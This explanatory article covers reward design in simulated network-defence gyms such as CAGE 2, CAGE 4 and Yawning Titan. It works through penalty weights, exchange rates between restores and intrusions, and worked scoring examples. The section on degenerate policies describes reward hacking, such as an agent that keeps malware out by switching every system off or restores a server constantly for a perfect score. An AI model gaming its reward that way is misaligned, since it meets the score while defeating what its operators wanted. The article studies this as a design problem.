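# Reward Design and Operational Costs in Network Defence Gyms

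## How a network defence gym scores a defender

A network defence gym is a simulated computer network in which a software agent learns to respond to intrusions. At each turn the agent picks a defensive action, the simulator works out the consequences, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that grades them. Over many thousands of turns, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. This is reinforcement learning, the method that produced programs that beat expert humans at Atari games and Go. In a 2023 survey with the Alan Turing Institute in London, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, credited part of the method's spread to the "gym", a software format from OpenAI that lets any learning agent plug into a simulation.

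An agent that learns by trial and error makes many errors, so it trains in a simulator, or gym, rather than on a working network. The gym's designers also have to write the rule that scores the agent. Chess can be scored by wins and losses, but network defence has no equivalent because an attacker can always come back. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the defender never reaches a state that counts as having won. The designers therefore have to decide how heavily to penalise an infected laptop, an interrupted service, and the wiping of a machine that turns out to be clean. The agent then learns to minimise those penalties, whether or not they are sensible.

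### The network and the agents on it

Many published results come from the CAGE Challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), a series of public competitions that run on CybORG, a simulator from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second competition, CAGE 2. The defender protects a small factory network of thirteen hosts, which are individual computers or servers. The hosts are divided into three subnets: user machines, the servers that support them, and an operational group whose main server keeps the factory running.

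The red agent is the attacker. In CAGE 2 it starts each episode in control of one user machine, and it needs five moves to do real damage. It finds the other machines on a subnet, identifies the services they run, exploits a weakness in one of those services, escalates from ordinary user privileges to full administrator control ("root"), and performs Impact, the action that disrupts the operational server. The organisers scripted three red agents, none of which learns. One takes the shortest route to the operational server, another works through every host in a subnet before moving on, and the third does nothing, to test whether a defender can recognise a quiet network.

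The blue agent is the defender and the one being trained. Green agents stand in for ordinary users. In CAGE 2, a green agent simulates user activity and sets off false alarms (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). Green agents do more in *CAGE Challenge 4* (2024), from the Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries. Every host there has a green agent that either works locally or contacts a service elsewhere, and occasionally one opens a phishing email and lets in the red agent, the attacker. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 25 specialists, warns that without simulated users, blue may learn a defence that succeeds but badly disrupts normal traffic.

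In one step of CAGE 2, red acts, blue acts, the simulator updates the network, and blue receives a reward and a new observation. Blue never sees exactly which machines red controls, only alerts and the results of its own checks. At each step it chooses one of 145 actions, most of which pair a type of action with a target. Because blue moves second, it can evict an attacker who broke in earlier in the same step. The simulator computes the reward at the end of the step, so that break-in does not affect the score. Bates and colleagues identified this gap in the standard way of evaluating these agents.

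An episode lasts a fixed number of steps (30, 50 or 100 in CAGE 2, and 500 in CAGE 4), after which the network returns to its starting state. Real networks do not reset this way. Hicks and colleagues argue that the cut-off biases agents towards short-term wins, because agents lose no reward for anything that happens after the last step.

### What the defender can do

Blue's actions differ in their effects on an intruder and on everyone else. The table describes them as they work in CAGE 4, where an agent must wait for each action to finish.

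| Action | Effect on the attacker | Effect on ordinary users | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | None; collects alerts from across the network | None | 1 (runs by default) |
| Analyse | None; reveals suspicious files on one host | None | 2 |
| Decoy | Exploits against the fake service fail and alert blue | None; users never contact decoys | 2 |
| Remove | Stops malicious processes on a host | No outage | 3 |
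| Restore | Resets the host to a clean state, which evicts the attacker | The host is unavailable in the meantime | 5 |
| Block traffic (isolation) | Cuts the attacker's route to or from a zone | Anyone who needs that route loses it until blue reopens it | 1 |

Much of the difficulty is in choosing between Remove and Restore. Remove is less disruptive, but in CAGE 2 it works only while red has an ordinary user's privileges. Once red has root, only Restore can evict it. Red's escalation to root always succeeds unless blue evicts it first, and some exploits give red root immediately. A blue agent with partial information therefore often cannot tell whether Remove will work. Restore works either way, so if it carried no penalty there would be little reason to use anything else.

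Resetting a machine is fairly drastic outside the simulator. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a defence agent from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm whose resets reboot the target, renew its credentials and change its network address. On an industrial network, such a reset can briefly interrupt the physical process.

### Reward, return and discounting

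A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. It can be a neural network, or it can be a single sentence such as "restore the server at every step". The return is the sum of the rewards the policy collects. Hicks and colleagues give the standard definition, in which $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

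In a gym with fixed-length episodes, the sum of rewards stops at the last step. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. A penalty 100 steps away has about 37% of its full weight at $\gamma = 0.99$ and less than 1% at $\gamma = 0.95$. The organisers of CAGE 2 scored entries with $\gamma = 1$, adding up all the rewards in an episode with equal weight. An agent can therefore train on a discounted return but have its published score calculated from the undiscounted sum.

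### Three kinds of price in one number

The reward in a network defence gym usually combines three kinds of penalty. A state penalty applies at every step while something is wrong, typically while red holds a host. An event penalty applies when something bad happens, such as a successful Impact or a user's failed request. An action cost applies whenever blue takes a particular action, whether or not it was needed. CAGE 2 has all three, with a state penalty for every host on which red has root, an event penalty for Impact and an action cost for Restore.

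State penalties accumulate over time, so a small one that lasts a whole episode can outweigh a large one-off event penalty. Action penalties do not depend on the state of the network. This matters for lost service, which a designer can penalise either through the action that causes it or directly. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), which reuses CAGE 2's rules, explains the penalty on Restore as a simulation of the disruption that a reset causes in an operational system. That penalty is the same however many people were using the machine. In CAGE 4, blue instead loses points when a green agent cannot work, for instance because blue is restoring its host.

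Over an episode without discounting, the three kinds of price add up to

$$G = -(w_s N_s + w_e N_e + w_a N_a)$$

where $N_s$ counts the steps that hosts spend in a bad state (one host for one step is one unit), $N_e$ the bad events and $N_a$ the charged actions, and each $w$ is the weight on that item. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ranking of policies exactly as it was. Only the ratios matter, and a ratio of weights is an exchange rate. If $w_a / w_s$ equals 5, then one restore is worth its price when it prevents at least five host-steps of compromise, leaving events aside. Whoever sets the two weights has decided how much interruption a given amount of security justifies, even if they chose the numbers only to make training run smoothly.

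The size of the restore penalty can determine which policy scores better, as a toy network with a single server shows. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and red moves first in each step. Red breaks into the server once, at step 20, and stays there unless blue evicts it. Blue loses 1 point for every step that ends with red on the server, and also receives a penalty for every restore. A policy of never restoring leaves red in place from step 20 to step 100, which is 81 steps, for a return of −81. A policy of restoring at every step keeps red out at the end of every step but incurs 100 restore penalties. If the penalty is 1 point, constant restoring returns −100, so never restoring is better. If the penalty is half a point, constant restoring returns −50 and is better. The two policies score the same when the penalty is 0.81 points.

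The network is the same in both cases. A defender that constantly restores the server keeps it always resetting, while one that never restores it leaves an intruder with free access for four-fifths of the episode. Changing one reward weight determined which outcome counted as the better defence.

Discounting also changes the break-even charge. Red arrives only at step 20 while the restore charges begin at step 1, so a discount factor below 1 reduces the weight of the intrusion relative to the restore charges. The break-even charge falls to about 0.73 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and to about 0.37 at $\gamma = 0.95$. With a charge of half a point and $\gamma = 0.95$, training would favour never restoring, while a plain sum of rewards would favour constant restoring.

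### Dense rewards, sparse rewards and degenerate policies

Most gyms use dense rewards, which score many states and actions at nearly every step. These speed up learning because a beginner agent acting at random gets plenty of feedback. But the designer has to set many relative values, and Bates and colleagues object that dense rewards draw "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences between network states and actions". Hicks and colleagues give an example of an unintended equivalence, a reward that treats restoring a user's machine the same as restoring an operational server.

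Sparse rewards score only a few goal states. One that Bates and colleagues use gives 1 point for each step on which red holds no host, and nothing otherwise. Such rewards make learning hard in many problems because the agent may explore for a long time before it reaches a goal by chance. This is less of a problem in network defence, where an episode begins at or near the goal of a clean network. The defender can therefore earn a reward for keeping the network clean from the first steps. A sparse penalty for a disaster gives the defender less to learn from as it improves, because disasters become rarer.

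A sparse reward of this kind has fewer weights to argue about, but leaving restores out still sets their penalty to zero. Suppose the toy server earns 1 point for each step that ends without red on it, with no penalty for restoring. Constant restoring then scores a perfect 100, even though it keeps the server out of service for the whole episode. A third policy, which restores once on the step after an alarm, scores 99 because it loses the step on which red breaks in.

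A degenerate policy is a learned behaviour that scores well through a crude routine an operator would reject. CSET gives the extreme example of an agent that is meant to keep malware off all systems and does so by switching them all off. Hicks and colleagues use the broader term "reward hacking" for any way of maximising the reward without producing a valid defence.

The toy example's result is fragile, since a penalty of just over a hundredth of a point per restore would make the alarm-driven policy score higher again. Knowing which policy scores best also does not establish which one a learning algorithm will find. The example assumes that the alarm is always right. If green agents set off false alarms, a defender that restores on every alert will reset healthy machines, and the difference between it and constant restoring will shrink as false alarms become more frequent.

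### Use outside the simulator

These gyms are research tools, and no source reports a defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. CSET found in 2023, after literature reviews and 23 interviews with people in government, academia and industry, that no organisation had put an autonomous cyber defence system into operational use. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and that surveys place the field at the research stage. Neither finding rules out a military or commercial system that its owners have not disclosed.

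Automated response is already common. Rice and colleagues note that security teams run playbooks, scripted rules that isolate or reimage a machine without human involvement when a known attack signature appears. Letting a learned policy decide when to do this remains untried in production.

Some projects have moved part of the way from simulation to real networks. A British defence research programme moved an agent trained in PrimAITE, a simulator, onto PalisAIDE, a test environment of virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues relay a report that this had some success but took significant engineering effort. The KTH team ran repeated attacks on a container replica of an industrial network over 14 days and trained its agent on the traffic. The best version performed nearly as well as a comparison agent that could see the whole network, but it relied on a built-in model of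 how the attacker behaves, and the team did not study other network layouts or attack types. According to Help Net Security, a trial on an industrial testbed is still only planned, and the researchers list operational safety as future work.

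## Penalties for compromised hosts and fixed prices for defensive actions

The first two CAGE Challenges scored defenders with the same four numbers. TTCP's *cage challenge* page dates the first competition from August 2021 to February 2022 and the second from April to July 2022. Both used the thirteen-host factory network, and the second gave blue many more actions to choose from. Foley and Highnam (2024), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the agent that won the first competition. Blue lost 0.1 points for each ordinary host on which red had administrator access, 1 for each server, 10 when red disrupted the operational server, and 1 for each restore. Kiely and colleagues write the rule for the second competition as a formula that the simulator evaluates at every step:

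$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - b - 10\,m$$

Here $h$ is the number of ordinary hosts on which red has root, and $s$ is the number of servers on which it does. The term $b$ is 1 if blue used Restore in that step and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is 1 if red carried out a successful Impact.

| What happens in the step | Kind of price | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red has root on a user machine or an operational host | State, for each host | −0.1 |
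| Red has root on an enterprise server or the operational server | State, for each server | −1 |
| Red performs Impact on the operational server | Event | −10 |
| Blue uses Restore on any machine | Action | −1 |
| Blue uses Monitor, Analyse, Remove, a decoy or Sleep (no action) | Action | 0 |
| Red has only ordinary user access to a machine | State | 0 |

The formula subtracts 1 from $h$ because red starts every episode with root on one machine, User 0, and blue can never evict it from there. Foley and Highnam say the permanent foothold prevents trivial solutions. Without it, a single Restore at the start could end the attack. Because blue loses no points for this foothold, the best possible total is 0. To reach it, blue has to keep red from getting root anywhere else and never use Restore.

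Most of blue's actions carry no penalty, and some of them work well. Claypoole and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, found that decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given red privileged access directly. Red could also hold ordinary user access on every machine in the network without changing the score until it escalated its privileges on one of them.

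*Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024) describes the penalties as proportional to each host's importance to the organisation, with the operational server at the top, but the formula has only two levels. Root on the operational server carries the same penalty as root on any enterprise server. The three hosts beside the operational server carry the same penalty as an office laptop, although Kiely and colleagues count them among the machines the network needs to function. The operational server's penalty exceeds an enterprise server's only when red performs Impact on it.

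### What one Restore is worth

Dividing the weights by one another gives the exchange rates.

| One Restore costs as much as | One Impact costs as much as |
|---|---|
| 1 step of red having root on a server | 10 Restores |
| 10 host-steps of red having root on user machines | 10 steps of red having root on a server |
| a tenth of an Impact | 100 host-steps of red having root on user machines |

Restoring a server makes up for its 1-point penalty almost at once, with a net saving of one point if red would otherwise have kept root for two more steps. Restoring a user machine carries the same penalty but saves only 0.1 points for each step that red would have stayed, so it breaks even after ten steps. In a 30-step episode, restoring a user machine at step 21 only just breaks even, and doing so later loses points unless it also stops red from moving on to something more valuable. A defender that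 leaves red on user machines near the end of an episode is therefore responding correctly to the rewards.

Apart from User 0, the network's ordinary hosts are four user machines and three operational hosts. If red had root on all seven, blue would lose 0.7 points per step, which is less than it loses for one server.

The score is a single total, so very different episodes can produce the same number. The winning agent of CAGE 1 averaged −8.09 over 100 steps against the attacker that heads straight for the operational server. Eight restores or eight steps of red having root on a server would give roughly that score. Foley and Highnam take every average being better than −10 as a sign that, on average, red never compromised the operational server. The averages are too weak to support this, because −8.09 would also fit a test in which a tenth of the episodes ended in Impact and the others went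 somewhat better than average.

Against the attacker that does nothing, red never gains root on a new machine and never performs Impact, so blue's score is minus the number of times it used Restore. Foley and Highnam report 0.0 in these tests, which means their agent never used Restore.

*Beyond CAGE* reproduces the organisers' baselines, which give an idea of the other end of the scale. Against the attacker that takes the shortest route, a defender that never acts scored −218.65 over 30 steps, −480.17 over 50 and −1,134.03 over 100. Each additional step therefore lost about 13.1 points, which matches the formula if red has root on one user machine (0.1) and three servers (3) and performs Impact at every step (10). A baseline that responds only with Restore scored −184.34 over 100 steps against the same attacker. Blue can use Restore at most once per step, so restore charges account for at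 most 100 of those points, and red's access or Impact accounts for at least 84.

The same figure of 13.1 turns up in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025), as the worst single step in 100,000 steps of a defender acting at random. The paper uses it to rescale the reward to a range from −2.5 to 2.5:

$$r^{\text{new}} = \frac{r + 13.1}{13.1} \times 5 - 2.5$$

Blue now receives 2.5 points for a perfect step and a positive reward for most good ones. The rescaling multiplies every penalty by the same factor and adds a constant, so in an episode of fixed length it preserves the relative sizes of the penalties and the ranking of policies. A Restore still has the same penalty as one server-step. Scores can fall below the range if red has root on all seven ordinary hosts and all four servers and performs Impact while blue wastes a Restore on User 0. The original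 penalty for that step is 15.7 points, which becomes a score of about −3.5 on the new scale.

### A scored episode

The short, invented episode below applies the formula step by step. Red starts from User 0 and follows the usual chain of scanning, probing, exploiting and escalating. Each exploit first gives it ordinary user access. Red moves first in each step, as always in CAGE 2.

| Step | Red | Blue | Reward | Total |
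|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scans the user subnet | Monitor | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Probes user machine A | Monitor | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Exploits A | Analyse on machine B | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Escalates to root on A | Restore on B, after a false alarm | −0.1 − 1 | −1.1 |
| 5 | Scans the enterprise subnet | Monitor | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| 6 | Probes an enterprise server | Monitor | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| 7 | Exploits the server | Analyse on A | −0.1 | −1.4 |
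| 8 | Escalates to root on the server | Remove on the server, too late | −0.1 − 1 | −2.5 |
| 9 | Scans the operational subnet | Analyse on the server | −0.1 − 1 | −3.6 |
| 10 | Probes the operational server | Restore on the enterprise server | −0.1 − 1 | −4.7 |
| 11 | Exploits the enterprise server again | Remove on the server, which works | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| 12 | Exploits it again | Remove, which works | −0.1 | −4.9 |
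| 13 | Exploits it again | Remove, which works | −0.1 | −5.0 |

The final score of −5.0 comes from penalties of 1 point for ten steps of root access on machine A, 2 points for two steps of root access on the server, and 2 points for two restores. Each restore carried a 1-point penalty, although one stopped the attack and the other needlessly wiped a healthy machine and interrupted its user.

The score at step 10 would have been the same if blue had only monitored, because the penalty for the Restore equals the penalty for leaving red on the server for that step. Without the Restore, however, red exploits the operational server at step 11 (−1.1), escalates at step 12 (−2.1) and performs Impact at step 13 (−12.1). The episode then ends at −20.0, and each further Impact would subtract another 12.1.

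Blue never cleans up machine A, and the penalties favour that choice too. A Restore at step 5 would have lost blue 1 point and saved 0.9 over the remaining nine steps. It would also have removed one of red's launching points, but red could still have used User 0.

### False alarms without lost work

Ordinary users affect a CAGE 2 score only through the false alarm at step 4. The green agent has no tasks that can fail, so the score does not depend on whether users can work. The penalty for a reset is one point, whether the host is an idle laptop or the server that runs the factory.

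Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, built a formal model of the challenge from its source code. They describe blue as balancing two conflicting aims, keeping services useful to clients and keeping the cost of attacks low. In their model, each machine's service state is 1 when clients can reach the service and 0 otherwise. Restore interrupts the service temporarily, and Impact stops it.

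To a client, an operational server is unavailable whether blue is restoring it or red has disrupted it. Blue loses 1 point for the restore and 10 for the disruption, plus a point for each step on which red still has root on the server. A designer could defend the gap on the grounds that blue chooses when to reset a server and knows that it will come back, whereas an attacker who can stop a service may also be able to do things that the simulator does not model. The formula gives no way to check whether ten to one is the right allowance for those wider powers.

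### Yawning Titan's price list

Yawning Titan is a simpler simulator from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). It represents a network as a graph, with machines as nodes and connections as lines between them. In *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022) explain that they deliberately left out operating systems, users and passwords so that new methods would be quick to test. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which compares several simulators, notes that Yawning Titan has only one type of node. Unlike CAGE, it therefore doesn't distinguish laptops from servers, and restoring any node deducts the same amount from the reward.

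Blue can do more here than in CAGE 2. It can isolate a node by disabling all its connections, reconnect it later, deploy a deceptive node, or make a node harder to attack by reducing its vulnerability. The default reward function, `standard_rewards`, sets the reward or penalty for each of these actions. Blue takes one action per step and receives half a point for doing nothing, so every other action also gives up that half point. The third column includes this loss.

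| Blue's action | Reward | Cost compared with doing nothing | The same cost in restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability | −0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Restore a node | −1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| Isolate a node | −10 | 10.5 | 7 |

The penalty for an isolation is ten times the penalty for a restore, or seven times if both include the half-point idling bonus that blue forfeits by acting. This comparison assumes a fixed number of steps. If the game can end early because red wins, the bonus also gives blue a small incentive to survive.

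Under one reward used with Yawning Titan, blue loses points for compromised nodes only when they make up more than 30% of the network. In a 25-node network, the size of an example that Andrew and colleagues illustrate, red can hold seven nodes without triggering this penalty. CAGE 2 has no such allowance for machines on which red has root. In one of Bates and colleagues' (2026) Yawning Titan experiments, blue loses a point for every compromised node at every step, in addition to action penalties. Seven compromised nodes would therefore lose blue 7 points per step under that rule, but none under the 30% rule in the 25-node network.

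Placing a decoy in CAGE 2 carries no penalty, while adding a deceptive node in Yawning Titan carries eight times the penalty of a restore. This difference may partly reflect what the actions do, since CAGE 2 puts a fake service on an existing machine and Yawning Titan adds a new node. Even so, a defender trained in CAGE 2 would learn to use decoys wherever they might help, while one trained in Yawning Titan would use them only when it expected a large benefit.

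Reducing vulnerability costs less than restoring, and its value depends on the attacker. Andrew and colleagues give the percentage chance that an attack succeeds as

$$AS = \frac{100 \times RS^2}{RS + (1 - v)}$$

where $RS$ is red's skill and $v$ is the node's vulnerability, both on a scale up to 1. For an attacker with a skill of 0.5, lowering a node's vulnerability from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of success from 50% to 25%. For an attacker with a skill of 1, the same change cuts it from 100% to about 67%. Whether hardening is a better buy than waiting and restoring depends on a setting that blue does not control.

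Isolation also has a fixed action cost, so blue loses the same 10 points whether it reconnects the node on the next step or leaves it cut off until the end. In a long episode, blue loses those points only once for a permanent isolation, but it may have to restore a node many times if red keeps attacking it. Seven restores have the same total action cost as one isolation, so blue loses fewer points by isolating a node that would otherwise need eight or more restores.

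Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards* shows that users can replace the default reward function with one of three other built-in functions, `one_per_timestep`, `safe_nodes_give_rewards` and `punish_bad_actions`. Judging by their names, these appear to give a point for each step, give points for nodes that red does not hold, and penalise poor choices of action. Users can also add a reward for surviving to the last step or a penalty for losing, both of which are zero by default. One setting scales the reward for winning by the share of the network that blue still controls, and another reduces the penalty for losing late in the game.

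The individual prices are not among these settings. To make isolation cost 3 points, a user has to copy a built-in function, edit it and select the copy. This is a small job for a programmer, but it means users can easily keep the default prices without considering any of them. Researchers can also avoid a price by removing the action. *Less is more?* (2025), for example, an earlier study of rewards in Yawning Titan, leaves out isolation and gives blue only scanning, restoring and, in some runs, decoys.

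### The reasons behind the numbers

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, attribute the penalty for Restore to the disruption of benign users, and the different penalties for compromise to the importance of each system. Kiely and colleagues call Restore "costly" and say the whole formula reflects blue's goal of limiting red's presence while keeping the network running.

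Andrew and colleagues give a more practical reason. In their own experiment, blue can only restore or isolate, and they penalise both actions to avoid trivial solutions such as disconnecting every node. They concede that disconnecting every node is sometimes the best option in a hostile environment, and point out that shutting down a node could be the best move against an attacker but still have a huge financial cost because of the services it runs.

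These reasons justify a penalty for defensive actions, but not its size. Any sufficiently large penalty would stop a defender from disconnecting every node, so this argument gives no reason to choose 10 points over 5 or 50. The origin of the CAGE weights is similarly unclear. A server's importance to the organisation explains why compromising it should carry a larger penalty than compromising a laptop, but not why the penalty should be ten times larger. The weights 0.1, 1 and 10 look like orders of magnitude chosen for convenience, though no published account confirms this. Bates and colleagues (2026) object that designers set such rewards by human judgment, and that accurately representing human knowledge this way is impractical.

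Convenient reward values may be good enough for a competition, since every entrant faces the same values and the organisers need some way to rank entrants. But CAGE 2 became a standard benchmark after the competition closed. Hammar and colleagues counted more than 30 methods that researchers had tested on it by October 2024. Their own method provably converges to an optimal strategy, but the proof takes the model's objective as given, so it does not show that the objective weighs a reset correctly against an intrusion. The scores also depend on the version of the simulator, because the organisers fixed two bugs in August 2022, after the competition had ended. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks retrained the winning agent on the corrected version before using it as their baseline.

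## Scoring lost service through simulated users

CAGE Challenge 4, which TTCP ran from February to May 2024, dropped the penalties for compromised hosts. Blue loses points when a simulated user cannot work, when a user connects to a service that red has compromised, and when red carries out Impact. Red can hold root on a laptop for a hundred steps without blue losing points if it causes none of these events. Blue also loses one point for each Restore, although Rice and colleagues point out that the reward tables in the README (the guide published with the code) omit this penalty.

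Under this design, an outage matters only if a simulated user needed the service. This is closer to the goal of network defence that Hicks and colleagues describe, which is to minimise an adversary's disruption while normal users carry on. The reward they give as typical of existing gyms subtracts 2 points for a compromised host and 1 for a restore, adds 0.1 for leaving the network alone, and has no term for users.

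### What a user does in one step

According to the CAGE Challenge code documentation, each simulated user in CAGE 4, called a green agent, randomly chooses at each step to work locally, contact a service or sleep.

A user's local work fails if their machine has no services, and it can fail if red has made those services unreliable, according to the CAGE Challenge documentation for the local work action. Red makes services unreliable with the DegradeServices action, which needs root on the host. CAGE Challenge's *Degrade Services* tutorial adds that the more red degrades a service, the less likely the user's work is to succeed.

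When a simulated user requests a service elsewhere, it picks a destination from the subnets that the current mission phase allows. The simulator then checks that a route exists and that the destination has an active, reliable service (CAGE Challenge documents both checks). The request can fail either check, and a closed firewall blocks it whether or not red is nearby.

By default, each local task or request by a simulated user has a 1% chance of raising a false alert, and each local task has a further 1% chance of letting red in through a phishing email. A subnet has 3 to 10 user machines and 1 to 6 servers, so ten hosts is a reasonable average. Ten users would raise a false alert about once every 15 steps and open a phishing email about once every 30. The users who serve to measure lost service therefore also give blue reasons to interrupt it.

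### Prices that change with the mission

The scenario is a fictional military base that coordinates drone patrols. It has a headquarters, two deployed networks (A and B) and a contractor network from which operators control the drones. Each deployed network has a restricted zone and a more sensitive operational zone. An episode has a planning period, Phase 1, and then two missions, Phase 2A for network A and Phase 2B for network B.

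The table gives the points blue loses for each event, in the order failed local work / failed access to a service / Impact by red or a user's visit to a compromised service.

| Subnet | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
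| Operational zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |
| Internet | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

In Phase 1, blue loses 5 points for an Impact in the contractor network, 3 for one at headquarters, and 1 for one in any deployed zone. When mission A begins, the penalty rises to 10 in operational zone A and 3 in restricted zone A, falls to zero in the contractor network, and stays at 3 at headquarters. When mission B begins, the penalty falls back to 1 in operational zone A and rises to 10 in operational zone B.

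TTCP describes all missions as having the same low priority in Phase 1, yet the weights vary fivefold between subnets. The highest weights are for the contractor network, which no blue agent defends and where red always keeps a foothold. Blue cannot evict red from there, so it has little control over the 5 points lost to an Impact. However, blue's own firewall changes can cause requests to fail, so the 5 points lost for each failed request in effect discourage blue from cutting off the contractor.

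The penalties also differ between the two missions. A failed request in restricted zone B loses 1 point during mission A, but the same failure in restricted zone A loses 3 during mission B. An Impact there also loses 3 rather than 1. The README gives no reason for the difference, which may be deliberate or an error in a table with 63 entries.

During its own mission, the operational zone closes its links to every other network, but its users can still contact services inside it. Blue loses no points when a service request in the zone fails, but loses 10 points when a single user cannot work on their own machine.

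Blue's observations include the current phase, so a defender trained on this reward can learn to change its priorities when the mission changes. Other defenders are scored with the same reward weights without having trained on them. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, used language models as blue defenders and told them they were cybersecurity experts, but deliberately didn't tell them there was a reward function. When one language model played alongside four defenders that used the challenge's default strategy, average returns ranged from −2,888 to −4,620 across three models and three prompt styles. A team trained by reinforcement learning outscored a team made up entirely of language models. Some of that gap could be because only the first team had trained on the weights, but the experiments used small models and two episodes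 per setting, and they were not designed to separate the causes.

### One blocked link

Isolation in CAGE 4 closes the link between two subnets, and CAGE Challenge's *BlockTrafficZone* page compares it to a firewall rule. Blue loses points whenever a user tries and fails to use the closed link, until Blue reopens it. Closing the link has no fixed penalty.

Take the link between restricted zone A and the contractor network. Blue has an obvious reason to close it, because red starts in the contractor network and has to get out. In Phase 1 the communication policy allows traffic on this link in both directions. Suppose each subnet has ten users, a third of them contact a service at each step, and they spread their requests evenly over the subnets they may reach. Users in restricted zone A may reach six (their own, headquarters, the contractor, operational zone A, restricted zone B and the internet),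 and contractor users may reach five. If the block stops requests both ways, blue's expected loss per step is

$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 3 \;+\; 10 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times 5 \;\approx\; 1.7 + 3.3 = 5.0$$

Two-thirds of the loss comes from the contractor's users, whom blue does not even protect.

Now suppose blue leaves the link closed and the mission changes.

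| Phase | Failed request from restricted zone A | Failed request from the contractor | Expected loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2A | Users make none | Users make none | 0 |
| 2B | 3 | 0 | 2.0 |

During mission A, restricted zone A may communicate only with headquarters. Users no longer try the contractor link, so blue no longer loses points for blocking it. During mission B the policy allows the link again, and blue starts to lose points for a firewall rule it may have set hundreds of steps earlier.

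Yawning Titan deducts 10 points once for an isolation, however long it lasts. CAGE 4 would deduct 10 points for the block in this example within two steps of Phase 1, and nothing in Phase 2A. Closing links that the policy already forbids never incurs a penalty, so a sensible defender should do it whenever the phase changes, which is also ordinary firewall practice on real networks.

Whether the block is worth losing 5 points per step in Phase 1 depends on what red would otherwise do. An Impact in restricted zone A loses only 1 point at that stage, so most of the damage that would justify the block would have to happen elsewhere or later, for instance in operational zone A once its mission begins. The block also doesn't keep red out for good. CAGE Challenge's *Control Traffic Between Zones* tutorial warns that users in an isolated subnet can still let red in by clicking on phishing emails.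 The tutorial calls this rare, which is true for one user, but with ten users at the default rate it happens about once every 30 steps. Over 30 steps the block loses 150 points, as much as fifteen Impacts in operational zone A at the height of its mission.

### One five-step Restore

A Restore takes five steps, and the host's user may need the host during any of them. The user's failed requests count against blue, as Castro and colleagues also note, so blue is penalized for a Restore in two ways, through the flat one-point penalty and through the user's failures.

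The second payment depends on how the simulator treats the host in those five steps. The documentation for local work ties failure to missing or degraded services, so the user fails for the full five steps only if the Restore takes the host's services down for that long. The figures below assume that it does, and that the user's requests to other machines fail as well. On average the user attempts local work in five-thirds of the steps and a request in another five-thirds. The expected loss is

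$$\tfrac{5}{3} \times (w_{\text{local}} + w_{\text{access}})$$

where the two weights come from the row for the host's subnet.

| Host's subnet | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Restricted zone A | 6.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Operational zone A | 3.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Restricted zone B | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Operational zone B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 16.7 |

The flat point is added to the lost service, and makes up 1 of the 4.3 points in total for a headquarters machine and 1 of the 17.7 for an operational machine during its mission. Restoring a server may lose more points than the table shows, because other users' requests to that server can fail too.

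Restricted zone A becomes more important during mission A by two of the three measures, but the penalty for restoring a machine there falls from 6.7 points to 5.0. It falls because the penalty for failed access drops from 3 points to 1, which outweighs the rise in the penalty for failed local work from 1 point to 2.

These are averages over the user's random actions, and individual scores vary widely. In operational zone A during its mission, only local work counts. The chance that the user never attempts it in five steps is $(2/3)^5$, or about 13%, in which case blue loses no points through the user. If the user attempts it at every step, which has a 1 in 243 chance, blue loses 50 points. A defender can therefore get very different scores for restoring the same host twice under the same conditions.

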